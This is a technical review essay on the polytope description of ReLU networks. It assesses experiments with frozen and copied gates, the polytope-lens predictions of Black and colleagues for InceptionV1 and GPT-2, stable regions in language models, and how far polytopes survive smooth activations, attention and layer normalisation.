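SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and "averaging" means that the network averages each of its final feature maps over the whole image. Each number is the mean of the best test accuracy from each of five runs, which makes all the results slightly optimistic.

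Networks with frozen random gates clearly learned, but they did worse than ordinary networks in every row. Using gates from a trained network closed about half to nearly all of this gap. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is stored in its gates.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The value networks were trained on the same labelled images, so they could relearn whatever the original values contained. This shows only that the original values can be replaced once good gates are available. The values may still hold information, and the trained gates would not produce a working classifier with random values.

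### When the gates settle

Lakshminarayanan and Singh also copied gates from a convolutional network at six points during its training. Gates from epoch 10 led to 72 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 67 percent for random gates. Accuracy rose with each later copy, reaching 79.4 percent for gates from epoch 60. Most of the improvement over random gates came after epoch 10.

*Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández et al., 2026) proposes that activation patterns settle earlier than weights. It proves that a small enough change in the weights leaves the pattern of almost any given input unchanged, because pre-activations vary continuously with the weights and a nonzero one therefore keeps its sign. The proof does not specify how small the change must be, so experiments are needed to show whether patterns settle early in practice.

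After every training batch, they recorded the average size of the weight updates and the share of neurons that had switched between active and inactive on a fixed set of validation examples. They rescaled both curves to run from about 0 to 1 and averaged each over all of training. A low average means most of the change happened in a small part of training, typically near the start.

Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the average for the weights was 3.85 times the average for the patterns. The ratio varied a great deal between types of network:

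| Type of network | Combinations | Range of ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.71 to 1.23 |
| Convolutional | 7 | 1.12 to 3.6 |
| Transformer | 7 | 1.7 to 12 |

The average ratio is almost exactly 1 for the fully connected networks, which are the most similar to those in the earlier experiments on partitions. In the transformers, Pérez-Corral and colleagues tracked only the ReLU layers.

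They describe the ratio as a measure of relative change, not of when patterns stabilise. Because each curve is rescaled to its own peak, a burst of switching at the start makes all later switching look small. The optimiser may also matter. All the transformers used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a constant learning rate. Adam rescales its updates, so they need not shrink much during training, and this would raise the ratio even if the patterns did not settle unusually early.

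A low rate of switching can also add up. If one neuron in a thousand switches after each batch, and different neurons switch each time, a tenth of them will have switched after 100 batches. Slow switching late in training is therefore compatible with the steady improvement that Lakshminarayanan and Singh saw in the copied gates.

### The slopes before and after training

In *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens*, Ye (2025) looked at the affine formulas themselves. In a network without biases, each formula is a matrix of slopes, which Ye calls the effective weight matrix.

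Ye trained a small network on MNIST and calculated this matrix for 1,000 test images, leaving out the final classification layer. Ye then used t-SNE to plot the matrices in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. Before training, 0 and 6 already stood somewhat apart, 4, 7 and 9 were mixed together, and the images of 1 fell into several clusters. After training, most digits formed compact, separate groups.

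Some grouping is expected in the untrained network, because similar images switch on many of the same neurons even when the weights are random, and shared gates lead to similar slopes. The contrast between the two maps suggests that training makes the formulas more specific to each class, but Ye gives no numerical measure of the difference, and distances on a t-SNE map can be misleading.

The maps do not show whether the boundaries or the weights caused the change, because training the weights would change the matrices even with every gate frozen. One way to separate the effects is to calculate the matrices twice more, once with trained gates and initial weights and once with initial gates and trained weights.

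### How much accuracy depends on moving the boundaries

The experiments with frozen gates give a rough estimate of how much a network can learn while its gates stay random. Guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks with frozen random gates achieved about 98 percent of the ordinary network's improvement over guessing on MNIST and between 81 and 88 percent of it on CIFAR-10.

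The remaining gap in accuracy can still matter. On MNIST, networks trained normally with Adam were only two percentage points more accurate than networks with random gates, but they made less than half as many errors. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 8 to 13 points.

These figures depend on the size of the network, because having more random boundaries can partly make up for not moving them. Lakshminarayanan and Singh cite a test accuracy of 77.4 percent on CIFAR-10 for a calculation that corresponds to an infinitely wide convolutional network whose gates do not learn. This is 10 points better than their own finite network with random gates and 3 points worse than their best ordinary network. The comparison is inexact because the infinitely wide network had a specially designed architecture, but it suggests that much of the 13-point gap comes from having too few random boundaries. It also suggests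 that moving the boundaries lets a network of ordinary size do what would otherwise take far more neurons.

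## What does the polytope lens claim about trained networks, and how did its predictions fare?

If training stores much of what a network learns in its gates, the gates may help explain what it has learned. Black and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture published the polytope lens in September 2022. They tested it on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, and on GPT-2 small, a language model.

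### Neurons and directions with several meanings

Explaining a network requires choosing which parts to describe. Neurons are the obvious choice, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds to dog noses, metal poles, and perhaps boats. A neuron in GPT-2 Medium responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

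Feature directions are the usual alternative to polytopes for describing what a network represents. A layer of 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents more than 100 features, their directions can't all be at right angles. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. Activity along one direction also registers partly on others, but ReLU can suppress this interference if it is weak.

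Suppose the directions for dog noses and metal poles are 60 degrees apart. The next layer has one detector neuron for each, whose pre-activation is the activation's strength along that direction minus 0.6. A dog nose of strength 1 gives the nose detector 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the pole detector 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network detects only a nose. At strength 2, the detectors output 1.4 and 0.4, so the network also detects a pole that is not there. The activation's direction has not changed, but the pole detector switches on once the strength passes 1.2.

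Black and colleagues saw such changes in InceptionV1. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified the picture as a cheetah. They noted that a cheetah is still a big cat, so the direction had kept some of its meaning. They concluded that a direction is valid only over some range of activations, and that the theory of feature directions does not specify this range.

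### A feature as a group of polytopes

Black and colleagues applied the partition to hidden layers. If we treat one layer's activations as the input to the rest of the network, the later neurons divide that layer's activation space into polytopes, just as all the neurons together divide the space of images. Black and colleagues call a polytope's activation pattern across these later neurons its spline code.

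"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposed that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar affine maps. It measured the distance between two polytopes by counting the gates that differ between their codes (the Hamming distance). The proposal was meant to modify the theory that features are directions, since activations in nearby polytopes usually point in similar directions. The paper predicted that directions would keep their meaning at any scale within a single polytope.

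That last expectation is only approximately right, because the map on a polytope is affine and its constant term does not grow with the input. In the example with noses and poles, both detectors are on at strength 2, with outputs of 1.4 and 0.4, and at strength 10, with outputs of 9.4 and 4.4. The pole signal rises from 29 to 47 percent of the nose signal without any neuron switching. So some of the change caused by scaling does not come from crossing polytope boundaries.

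Black and colleagues acknowledged that polytopes are far harder to reason about than directions, and that polytopes would have to predict more than directions do to justify the added difficulty.

### Do similar codes mean similar maps?

The definition of a feature depends on polytopes with similar codes having similar affine maps. Neighboring polytopes differ in one gate, so Black and colleagues expected them to have similar maps, provided that no neuron has unusually large weights.

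The size of the change is easy to write down. Let g be the slopes of the switching neuron's pre-activation with respect to the input, and let u be the slopes of the outputs with respect to what that neuron passes on. When the neuron switches on, the matrix of slopes changes by the product

u gᵀ,

whose size is the length of u times the length of g. (Size here means the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.)

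In one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons with random weights and many inputs and outputs, about 500 neurons are on, and the matrix is the sum of their products. These products are nearly at right angles to one another, so the sum is about √500, or 22, times as large as a single product. Switching one neuron therefore changes the map by about 4.5 percent. Switching 100 neurons changes it by √(100/500), or 45 percent, even though 90 percent of the gates are unchanged.

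The step therefore holds when only a few gates switch, but the maps become dissimilar much faster than the codes do. The step also fails for individual neurons if the weights are uneven. A neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all five times the usual size contributes a product 25 times as large, and switching it alone would change the map by about 75 percent.

Random weights drawn from a normal distribution may satisfy the condition better than trained weights do, because training can make some neurons much more important than others. So the similarity of neighbouring polytopes is not evidence of learning, and training could even weaken it. Black and colleagues suggested the Frobenius norm for measuring the difference between maps, but in their experiments they compared codes and did not check how well code distance predicts map distance in InceptionV1 or GPT-2.

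### Clusters with a single meaning

Their first prediction was that a direction with several meanings overlaps with several regions that each have one meaning. To find such regions, they grouped activations with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense clusters of points. In InceptionV1, they used the activations at one fixed position in the image. In GPT-2 small, they used the activations of a layer's 3,072 hidden neurons on tokens (words and word fragments) from the Pile, a large text dataset.

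They judged that most of the clusters had a single meaning. Some clusters in InceptionV1 contained specific kinds of animal, and some in GPT-2 contained DNA sequences or particular emotional states. They then clustered the spline codes, ignoring the activation values, and again found coherent groups. One group in early layers of GPT-2 contained "http" and "https", and one in later layers contained different terms for the patients in a medical trial. Other groups consisted of decimal points or of phrases about spans of time. They were less certain about one group, which they labelled "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)".

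They were mildly surprised that the codes worked so well without the activation values. Their explanation was that each code stands for a list of linear inequalities, which confine the activation to a small region and so preserve much of the information about its size.

Random layers also produce codes that reflect similarity. In a wide random layer without biases, two inputs 18 degrees apart differ in about 10 percent of the gates, and two at right angles differ in half. So clusters of codes would largely match clusters of directions even if the layer had learned nothing. Black and colleagues reported no untrained control for the clusters and gave no figure for how many had a single meaning.

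Some of the clusters are still good evidence of learning. Before training, a language model normally gives each token its own random vector, so nothing would place "http" near "https" or one word for a patient near another. A control matters more for the clusters in InceptionV1, because similar photographs already have similar pixels.

It is harder to tell whether the clusters are evidence about polytopes. In the forum discussion of the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda distinguished two claims. The first is that a trained network gives similar inputs similar activations, which he found fairly intuitive. The second is that the values along one polysemantic direction fall into separate clusters, each with its own meaning. He would have found this surprising and strong evidence for the lens. Under the second claim, the neuron that responds to noses and poles might take values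 between 2 and 4 for noses and between 6 and 8 for poles.

The published experiments support only the first claim, because they clustered whole activation vectors, not positions along a direction. The prediction is also easy to satisfy as stated, because Black and colleagues counted a region as overlapping with a direction if the two have a nonzero inner product, which is true of almost any region and direction.

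Black and colleagues also found evidence against what they called a "strong" version of the lens, in which even the best directions would change meaning across polytope boundaries. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates every activation as a sum of a few shared directions, to layer 4 of GPT-2 small and extracted 64 directions. They compared each direction with the activations closest to it, coloured by the cluster of their spline codes. Most of the directions had a single meaning, and the same procedure found such directions in InceptionV1. They concluded that some feature directions stay coherent across all the polytopes of a layer.

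### Boundaries between classes

The second prediction was that boundaries are denser between inputs with different meanings than between similar ones. If feature directions are not at right angles, the network needs neurons that switch on or off between them to keep one feature from activating the detector for another. In the example, the pole detector is off for a nose of strength 1 and on for a pole of strength 1, so its boundary runs between the two.

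Black and colleagues measured boundary density in InceptionV1 by counting the gates that differed between the codes of two images' activations and dividing by the distance between those activations. In the trained network, but not in the untrained one, the density was lower for pairs of images from the same class than for pairs from different classes.

The difference was small, but the averages were measured precisely enough to make it statistically very clear. Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, gave t = −14.7 and a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, so this p-value overstates the certainty if the same image appears in several pairs.

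The gap widened in layers closer to the output, as they had expected. Two photographs of dogs can have very different lines and curves, which early layers detect, but both contain fur and a dog's face, which later layers detect.

Özkan and Hirsch later counted the switches exactly in far smaller networks on breast cancer data, and their results went in the same direction. There are three reasons to be more careful about InceptionV1.

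The untrained network was a poor control. Black and colleagues report that the activations of their untrained InceptionV1 converged on the same output for different inputs. They suspected a quirk of their version of the network, possibly its batch normalisation, but did not investigate. If later layers receive nearly the same activations for every image, their gates are unlikely to differ much between classes, whatever the boundaries look like. A random network that kept its inputs apart might also show no difference between classes.

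The measure also misses neurons that switch twice between the two points. A neuron that is on only for inputs between −1 and 1 is off at both −2 and 2, so its codes at those points match, even though a straight line between them crosses two of its boundaries. Such misses are probably more common over longer distances, and activations from different classes are usually further apart, so this error would tend to hide the predicted difference.

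A third problem could exaggerate it. Black and colleagues found that the trained network's boundaries are especially dense in a zone partway towards the origin of the activation space. A straight line between two equally long activations passes closer to the origin when the angle between them is larger. The midpoint's distance from the origin is 94 percent of the activations' length at 40 degrees and 71 percent at 90 degrees. Lines between classes may therefore cross more boundaries per unit of distance because they pass closer to the dense zone. A comparison with an untrained network that lacks this zone would not detect the effect.

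Another of their experiments largely avoids the problem. They moved between two activations along an arc, which stays at about the same distance from the origin if the two have similar lengths. At each position they estimated the density from 150 random points nearby. For InceptionV1's layer inception3a, the density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed most, but they called this trend relatively weak and the evidence tentative. Averages over 200 image pairs were less regular. In early layers the density dipped twice, with a rise in between, and in later layers it fell along the path.

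### Where a direction stops being valid

The third prediction is that dense boundaries mark the limits of the range over which a direction keeps its meaning. To test this, Black and colleagues multiplied an image's activation in inception3a by factors below and above 1, and recorded the network's class scores and the density of boundaries around each scaled activation. They expected the predicted class to change where the boundaries were dense.

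They found that the density of boundaries peaked about halfway between the original activation and the origin. As they scaled the activation up, boundaries became steadily sparser, but the predicted class still changed many times there. They called the prediction partly supported and suggested that dense boundaries mark only the inner limit of a direction's valid range.

The predicted class can change inside a single polytope, so the polytope description does not imply that a class change requires crossing a polytope boundary, let alone a dense region of boundaries.

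The controls also make the peak hard to interpret. It was absent in the untrained network, which suggests that training produced it. But the peak also appeared when Black and colleagues fed the trained network random activations drawn from a normal distribution. Random activations have no learned meanings for the boundaries to separate, so the peak seems to be a general property of the trained layers.

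Biases may explain part of the contrast. If an untrained network has no biases, its regions are cones, and scaling an activation never moves it out of its region. The boundaries are then densest at the origin, so no peak can appear further out.

Batch normalisation could produce a peak after training because it tends to place boundaries near the average activation. The average of many vectors is at most as long as the vectors are on average, so a dense zone around the average would often lie between the origin and a typical activation. Black and colleagues suspected instead that the peak is related to the way volume in high-dimensional spaces concentrates near the surface of a ball, though they said they were not sure. One could compare these explanations by repeating the experiment on an existing version of InceptionV1 without batch normalisation.

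### Splitting a network into parts

Even if all three predictions had held, they would not have given a way to divide a network into parts that people can understand separately. Clustering puts each activation in exactly one group, so if 20 features can each be present or absent, it may need a separate group for each of about a million combinations. Describing the same activations as sums of feature directions would take only 20 directions.

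Black and colleagues themselves compared clustering to a set of directions of which only one can be active at a time, and said that this is clearly not optimal. They were not sure whether the benefits of polytopes outweigh the drawbacks. They thought the lens might add little if a network represents most things along directions that are valid everywhere.

A forum reader asked how polytopes could help extract what a set of sunny photographs have in common and add it to a photograph of a duck. One author replied that a small region can combine several features, which clustering would not separate. The author suggested looking for directions in the space of spline codes, so that a feature would correspond to a set of gates that tend to switch together. But the same gate would probably belong to several such sets, so simply adding them would not always work.

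Black and colleagues also sketched a different kind of explanation, which they called representational flow, based on how regions move from layer to layer. Two photographs of cats may be far apart in pixel values, and the network has to bring them together by applying different affine maps to the polytopes that contain them. It may also have to separate two inputs that start close together. They did not work out an example in a trained network.

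### Larger regions in language models

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for regions by measuring a model's output directly. They used Qwen2 and OLMo language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each of two prompts, they recorded the activation at the last token after the first layer, then moved from one activation to the other in 50 steps. At each step, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the output had moved.

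For prompts that ended differently, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat stretches as stable regions and the jump as the boundary between them. For prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate.

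Randomly initialised models gave nearly straight curves for unrelated prompts too. The jumps became sharper during training and were sharper in larger models. This makes the stable regions a better sign of learning than the existence of polytopes. Results were similar in several other families of language models, though Gemma was an exception.

They also compared stable regions with polytopes. In Qwen2-0.5B, a path usually crossed only one boundary between stable regions, but hundreds or thousands of the last layer's 4,864 gates had different signs at its two ends. They concluded that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. This is compatible with defining a feature as a group of polytopes, but it suggests that a single polytope is far too small to be a useful unit.

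The comparison doesn't show where on the path the gates switched. If most of them switched during the jump, polytope boundaries would be dense where the output changes, as the lens would suggest. If they switched steadily along the whole path, the number of differing gates would be a poor guide to changes in the output. Counting the switches at each of the 50 steps would distinguish the two cases. Qwen2's gates are also smooth, so a change of sign only roughly corresponds to crossing a polytope boundary. Janiak and colleagues call their evidence about size indirect.

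The link between stable regions and meaning is also uncertain. In a larger set of prompt pairs from English books, the pairs with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token, and those with the sharpest jumps ended in different ones. One pair with a gentle curve was two unrelated passages that both ended in "the". After only one layer, the activation at the last position still depends heavily on the last token, so some of the regions may reflect that token more than the prompt's meaning.

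*From Directions to Regions* (2026) keeps the idea of regions but does not use gates to define them. It divides a language model's activations into overlapping regions, each with a centre and ten directions of its own along which the activations mainly vary. It then describes an activation by its region and its offset from that region's centre. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues fitted up to 32,000 such regions to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

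This resembles the locally valid directions that Black and colleagues wanted, but the regions follow the density of the data and need not match polytope boundaries. An activation can also belong partly to several regions. Broad topics such as emotions usually spanned several neighbouring regions, while some narrow regions contained a single word in different contexts.

Besides inspecting the clusters, Shafran and colleagues pushed activations towards a region's centre and checked whether the model's text moved towards the corresponding concept. In most settings this worked better than using features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express activations as sums of a few directions. The intervention tests whether a region affects the model's behaviour, which the clustering in the 2022 paper did not do. The result supports regions in general as units of explanation, but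 not polytopes in particular.

### From activations to weights

By 2025, two of the original authors, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, were working on a way to split a network's parameters into components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. It aims for components that are faithful to the original parameters and as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed to process any one input.

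This approach addresses the main weakness of clustering, because several components can be active for the same input. It also avoids describing polytopes one at a time. In a ReLU network, the affine map on each polytope is a product of the same weight matrices with different gates closed, so a decomposition of the weights applies to every polytope. The interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025) describes the method as a way to detect the mechanisms by which a network computes.

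Sharkey later continued this work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* describes a follow-up method for finding components that can be removed while the model's behaviour stays stable. In May 2026, Clive-Griffin, Bussmann and colleagues, with Sharkey as a core contributor, published a decomposition of a language model's parameters. Goodfire argues in its summary that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them. A spline code has the same limitation because it records which gates were open for an input but not the weights that opened them.

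## Does the polytope description hold for transformers and smooth activation functions?

Black and colleagues gave an exact polytope description for piecewise linear activation functions and suggested that "soft" polytopes might extend it to smooth ones. They recorded spline codes in two networks, including GPT-2 small, which uses a smooth activation function rather than ReLU. GPT-2 small also contains attention and layer normalisation, which the proof for fully connected networks does not cover.

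### Components that keep exact polytopes

The proof works for any operation that is affine on each of finitely many polytopes. Convolution, residual connections and batch normalisation after training meet this condition because they involve only affine maps.

Average pooling and max pooling also meet this condition. Average pooling replaces a group of numbers with their mean, which is a weighted sum with fixed weights. Max pooling keeps the largest number in a group. If the numbers are affine functions of the input, which number is largest changes only where two of them are equal, and those points lie on a hyperplane.

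With max pooling, the activation pattern must also record which number in each group was the largest. Huchette and colleagues note that an ordinary network can imitate a residual connection by using extra neurons to carry values past a layer. Two ReLU neurons per value are enough, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

### Smooth activation functions

GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, multiplies the pre-activation z by the probability that a number drawn from a standard normal distribution is below z. SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both are close to ReLU when z is far from zero, but they curve smoothly near zero, where ReLU has a corner.

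The polytope property fails for these activation functions because their graphs have no straight segments. The second derivative of GELU, for example, is zero only at z = ±√2, so GELU is not linear on any interval. A network of such neurons generally has no region where its output is affine.

GELU differs from ReLU by at most 0.17, and SiLU by at most 0.28. At a pre-activation of z = 3, the differences are only 0.004 for GELU and 0.14 for SiLU. How well ReLU approximates the activation function in a smooth network therefore depends on how large the network's pre-activations usually are.

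Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, replace the on/off decision with a probability. A ReLU neuron compares two formulas, 0 and z, and outputs the larger. In the soft version, each formula gets a weight proportional to e raised to its value, so the weight of the "on" formula is

eᶻ / (eᶻ + e⁰) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The neuron outputs the weighted average of z and 0, which is exactly SiLU. At z = 1 the neuron is 73 percent on and outputs 0.73. At z = 5 it is 99.3 percent on and outputs 4.97.

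The weights come from a statistical model in which the neuron's inputs belong to two bell-shaped clusters, one for each state. ReLU uses only the more probable cluster, while SiLU uses the probabilities of both. These probabilities also show how close the input is to the boundary, which a 0 or 1 does not.

A parameter β sets how sharp the choice is by multiplying z by β/(1 − β) before the weights are calculated. The function approaches ReLU as β approaches 1, equals SiLU at β = ½, and is the linear function z/2 at β = 0. With an adjustable β, it is called swish. Balestriero and Baraniuk do not derive GELU, but it has the same form with a different probability.

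In a whole network, the diagonal matrices Dₖ from the proof contain probabilities instead of ones and zeros. If we multiply everything out, the output is a weighted average of the affine formulas for all 2^N patterns, where each pattern's weight is the product of its neurons' probabilities. One pattern has all the weight in a ReLU network, but in a soft network the weight can be spread over many patterns, leaving little on any one. For example, if each of 1,000 neurons has a 99 percent probability of being in its more likely state, the most likely pattern has a weight of only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

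The weights also change whenever the input changes, so the averaged formula is exact at only one point, and even there its slope is wrong. At z = 1, the formula's slope is 0.73, while SiLU's slope is 0.93 because the weight grows with z.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace each smooth function with a small ReLU network that closely approximates it. They state that this preserves the model's prediction for every example in a chosen dataset, which holds if the error is less than half the gap between the two highest scores.

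But the resulting regions depend on the error tolerance the analyst chooses, so a GELU network has no definite number of polytopes without one. Straight segments of length 0.1 can follow GELU to within about 0.001. Reducing the error to 0.00001 requires segments of length 0.01, which gives each neuron ten times as many boundaries.

### Gated units

Many language models use gated units, which compute two weighted sums of the same input, apply an activation function to one, and multiply it by the other. The simplest version is

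ReLU(a·x) × (b·x).

The output is zero where the gate is closed and (a·x)(b·x) where it is open. This product is quadratic in x because the output depends on the size of the gate as well as on whether it is open. In the frozen-gate experiments of Fiat and colleagues, the gate could only be 0 or 1, so the output stayed linear on each region.

The gate of the unit h = ReLU(x₁) × x₂ switches at the line x₁ = 0. A neuron in the next layer with pre-activation h − 1 switches where x₁x₂ = 1 and x₁ is positive. This boundary is one branch of a hyperbola, so the region beyond it is not a polytope.

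Each further layer of gated units can double the degree of the polynomial that gives the output on a region with fixed gates. After ten layers, the degree may be 1,024.

SwiGLU, the most common gated unit, uses swish or SiLU for the gate, so its output is not a polynomial either. According to Ma and Wolfinger, the LLaMA models use SwiGLU and the GPT models use GELU. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares five open-weight designs (Solar Open, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3) and reports that SiLU is the only component they all share.

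*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an exception, an NVIDIA model that uses squared ReLU. Its neurons output exactly zero for negative pre-activations, so its on/off patterns are as well defined as those of a ReLU network. But a neuron that is on outputs z², where z is its pre-activation, so boundaries in later layers can also curve.

### Attention

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, keeps a vector of activations for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query vector with the key vector of every available token. Softmax turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses the weights to average the tokens' value vectors.

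This average would be a linear map if the weights were constant, but they depend on the input. Su and Liu (2026) note in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* that the resulting map is generally not affine on any open set.

Exact polytopes appear only in a limiting case. Softmax divides the scores by a temperature, and as the temperature approaches zero, all the weight goes to the token with the highest score. If the keys and values are also fixed, the queries that select a given token form a polytope on which the output is constant.

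At ordinary temperatures the token with the largest weight is still the same, so these boundaries remain exact. Su and Liu prove that the output differs from the winner's value vector by at most

D(N − 1)e^(−δ/τ),

where N is the number of tokens, τ is the temperature, δ is the winner's lead over every other score, and D is the largest distance from the winner's value vector to another one. With 1,000 tokens, a temperature of 1 and a lead of 10, the error is at most 4.5 percent of D. With a lead of 5 the bound is 6.7 times D, which is useless because the error can never exceed D. The hard version is therefore a good approximation when one token clearly wins, but the bound does not help when attention is spread over many tokens.

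In a real model the keys also depend on the input, so even the boundaries between winning tokens can be curved. For example, if a head gives one token the score xy, where x comes from that token and y from the current one, and gives a fixed starting token the score 1, the winning token changes on the hyperbola xy = 1. Su and Liu point out that such boundaries are generally quadratic.

They also calculate that, at zero temperature with fixed context keys, the maximum number of regions grows as N^(HL), where N is the length of the text, L is the number of layers and H is the number of attention heads per layer. This holds when H is smaller than the dimension of the residual stream. Their construction leaves out normalisation and uses specially chosen weights, like the folding network that produces a sawtooth. It does not predict how many regions training produces.

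*On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) constructs transformers that approximate piecewise linear functions. Attention computes the maxima, and the other layers compute the affine maps. A transformer can therefore imitate a polytope partition, though a trained one does not necessarily do so.

Ma and Wolfinger observe that attention becomes linear if the text has only one token, because that token always gets a weight of 1. For such a text, a transformer with piecewise linear activation functions and no normalisation has exact polytopes. For longer texts, they treat the contribution of the other tokens as a jump in the activation from one region of this single-token network to another.

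This led them to a method for reading activations in the middle of a model. They take a token's activation at some layer, turn off attention to the other tokens from there on, and see which word the remaining layers predict. They tested it on Phi-2, a small language model, with prompts that describe a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names and then ask which city the Louvre is in. The correct answer is still Paris. Phi-2 almost never gave the correct city in such tests, but reading its activation at layer 20 did in 31 to 56 percent of cases, depending on the city.

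This is some evidence that the correct answer was available inside the model, though Ma and Wolfinger chose the layer after seeing that factual answers tended to appear around it. It is little evidence for polytopes, because the method runs the model's ordinary smooth layers and only needs a prediction at the end, so it would work the same way if no region had flat sides. Ma and Wolfinger describe the prediction as the label of a whole region, but under a single affine map, different words can score highest in different parts of the same polytope.

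### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. A simpler version, RMSNorm, only divides by their root mean square. Both calculate the divisor from the current activations, whereas after training, batch normalisation uses a stored number. Doubling a vector of activations leaves its normalised version unchanged (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). An affine map can have this property only if it is constant, so normalisation is not affine.

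Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge this for RMSNorm but argue that it preserves the regions established by earlier computations. It does, but the layers after the normalisation still receive a curved function of the input, so the paper's exact result for one token does not cover a model with normalisation.

In the forum discussion of the 2022 paper, Neel Nanda argued that normalisation is a problem for the polytope lens. Rescaling an activation vector leaves a feature intact if the feature is a direction, but might change it if the feature is a polytope, because the vector might move into a different one. The scaling factor depends on all the features present at once, so it would be hard for a model to control. Nanda suggested that training should therefore strongly favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes.

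For example, suppose normalisation scales every vector to length 1 before it reaches the dog-nose detector described earlier. The detector is on when the strength of the nose direction is above 0.6, so a nose feature of strength 1 on its own switches it on. Adding an unrelated feature of strength 2 at right angles makes the vector √5 long. Normalisation then reduces the nose strength to about 0.45, and the detector switches off even though the nose strength before normalisation is still 1.

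One of the authors agreed that normalisation might favour directions, but said a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through the origin, the polytopes are unbounded cones and behave essentially like directions. The author added that each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation probably has to account for the nonlinearity somewhere. The team had not thought much about layer normalisation, the author said.

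The reply is correct for neurons without a bias. With RMSNorm, such a neuron switches where w·x = 0, because dividing x by a positive number cannot change the sign of w·x. Its boundary is therefore a hyperplane through the origin. Without the 0.6, the nose detector would stay on at any scale. A neuron with a bias switches at a fixed angle between x and w, so its boundary is usually a curved cone.

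Nanda answered that the theory of feature directions never assumed a linear network. The approach is to look for meaningful directions before and after each nonlinear step, and to treat the step as turning old directions into new ones. On this view, polytopes need not be the best units of explanation just because layers are nonlinear.

Another commenter suggested that some GPT-2 models may keep information about scale by having one very large component in the residual stream. If that component is 100 and the other features have a combined length of 10 at right angles to it, doubling those features lengthens the whole vector by only 1.5 percent, so after normalisation they are still 1.97 times as large as before. Nanda's problem would affect such a model less.

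### Exact and approximate statements about a current model

For a single prompt, an analyst can record every attention weight, gate value and normalisation factor. With these numbers held fixed, the model is an exact chain of affine maps up to its final scores, whatever activation functions it uses. The same maps would apply to every input in a polytope of a ReLU network, but in a current language model they generally apply only to the recorded prompt, because a small change in the activations changes the recorded numbers.

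Some exact polytopes remain inside individual layers. The last layer gives each vocabulary token a score that is an affine function of the final normalised activation, so the activations for which a given token scores highest form a convex polytope. Ma and Wolfinger use these polytopes to define a concept. The polytopes also exist with random weights, so any meaning in their arrangement must come from training.

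The signs of the gates in a single layer also divide the space of that layer's normalised inputs into polytopes. If the gates have no biases and the model uses RMSNorm, these regions are exact cones in the residual stream.

Mixture-of-experts models have another kind of exact boundary, where the set of selected experts changes. For each token, Nemotron 3 Nano activates 6 of the 128 small networks, or experts, in a layer. If the router computes affine scores and selects the six highest, the inputs that lead to a particular selection form a polytope defined by 6 × 122 = 732 inequalities. The selected networks are still nonlinear within that polytope.

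Statements about a neighbourhood of an input, or about several layers together, are usually approximate. The slope at one point can be used to predict the output nearby, but the error grows with distance. For a SiLU neuron at z = 1, the prediction is off by 0.001 at z = 1.1 and by 0.10 at z = 2. For a ReLU neuron, it would be exact everywhere above the boundary at z = 0.

Counting sign changes between two inputs is also a weaker measure in these models. When z goes from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, but the slope of SiLU only rises from 0.45 to 0.55. A spline code records the same change in both cases. Comparing the gates' values would distinguish a neuron that barely crosses zero from one that moves from firmly off to firmly on.

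## If a random network has polytopes too, what can polytopes explain about trained behaviour?

Neel Nanda remarked in 2022 that even a randomly initialised ReLU network manipulates polytopes. Proponents of the polytope lens therefore have to show that polytopes make it easier to work out what a trained network is doing.

### Why finding polytopes is not evidence of learning

An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second. By Bayes' theorem,

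odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

A ReLU network has polytopes with probability 1 whether training has given it some structure or its weights are still random. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is therefore 1, so finding polytopes doesn't change their odds.

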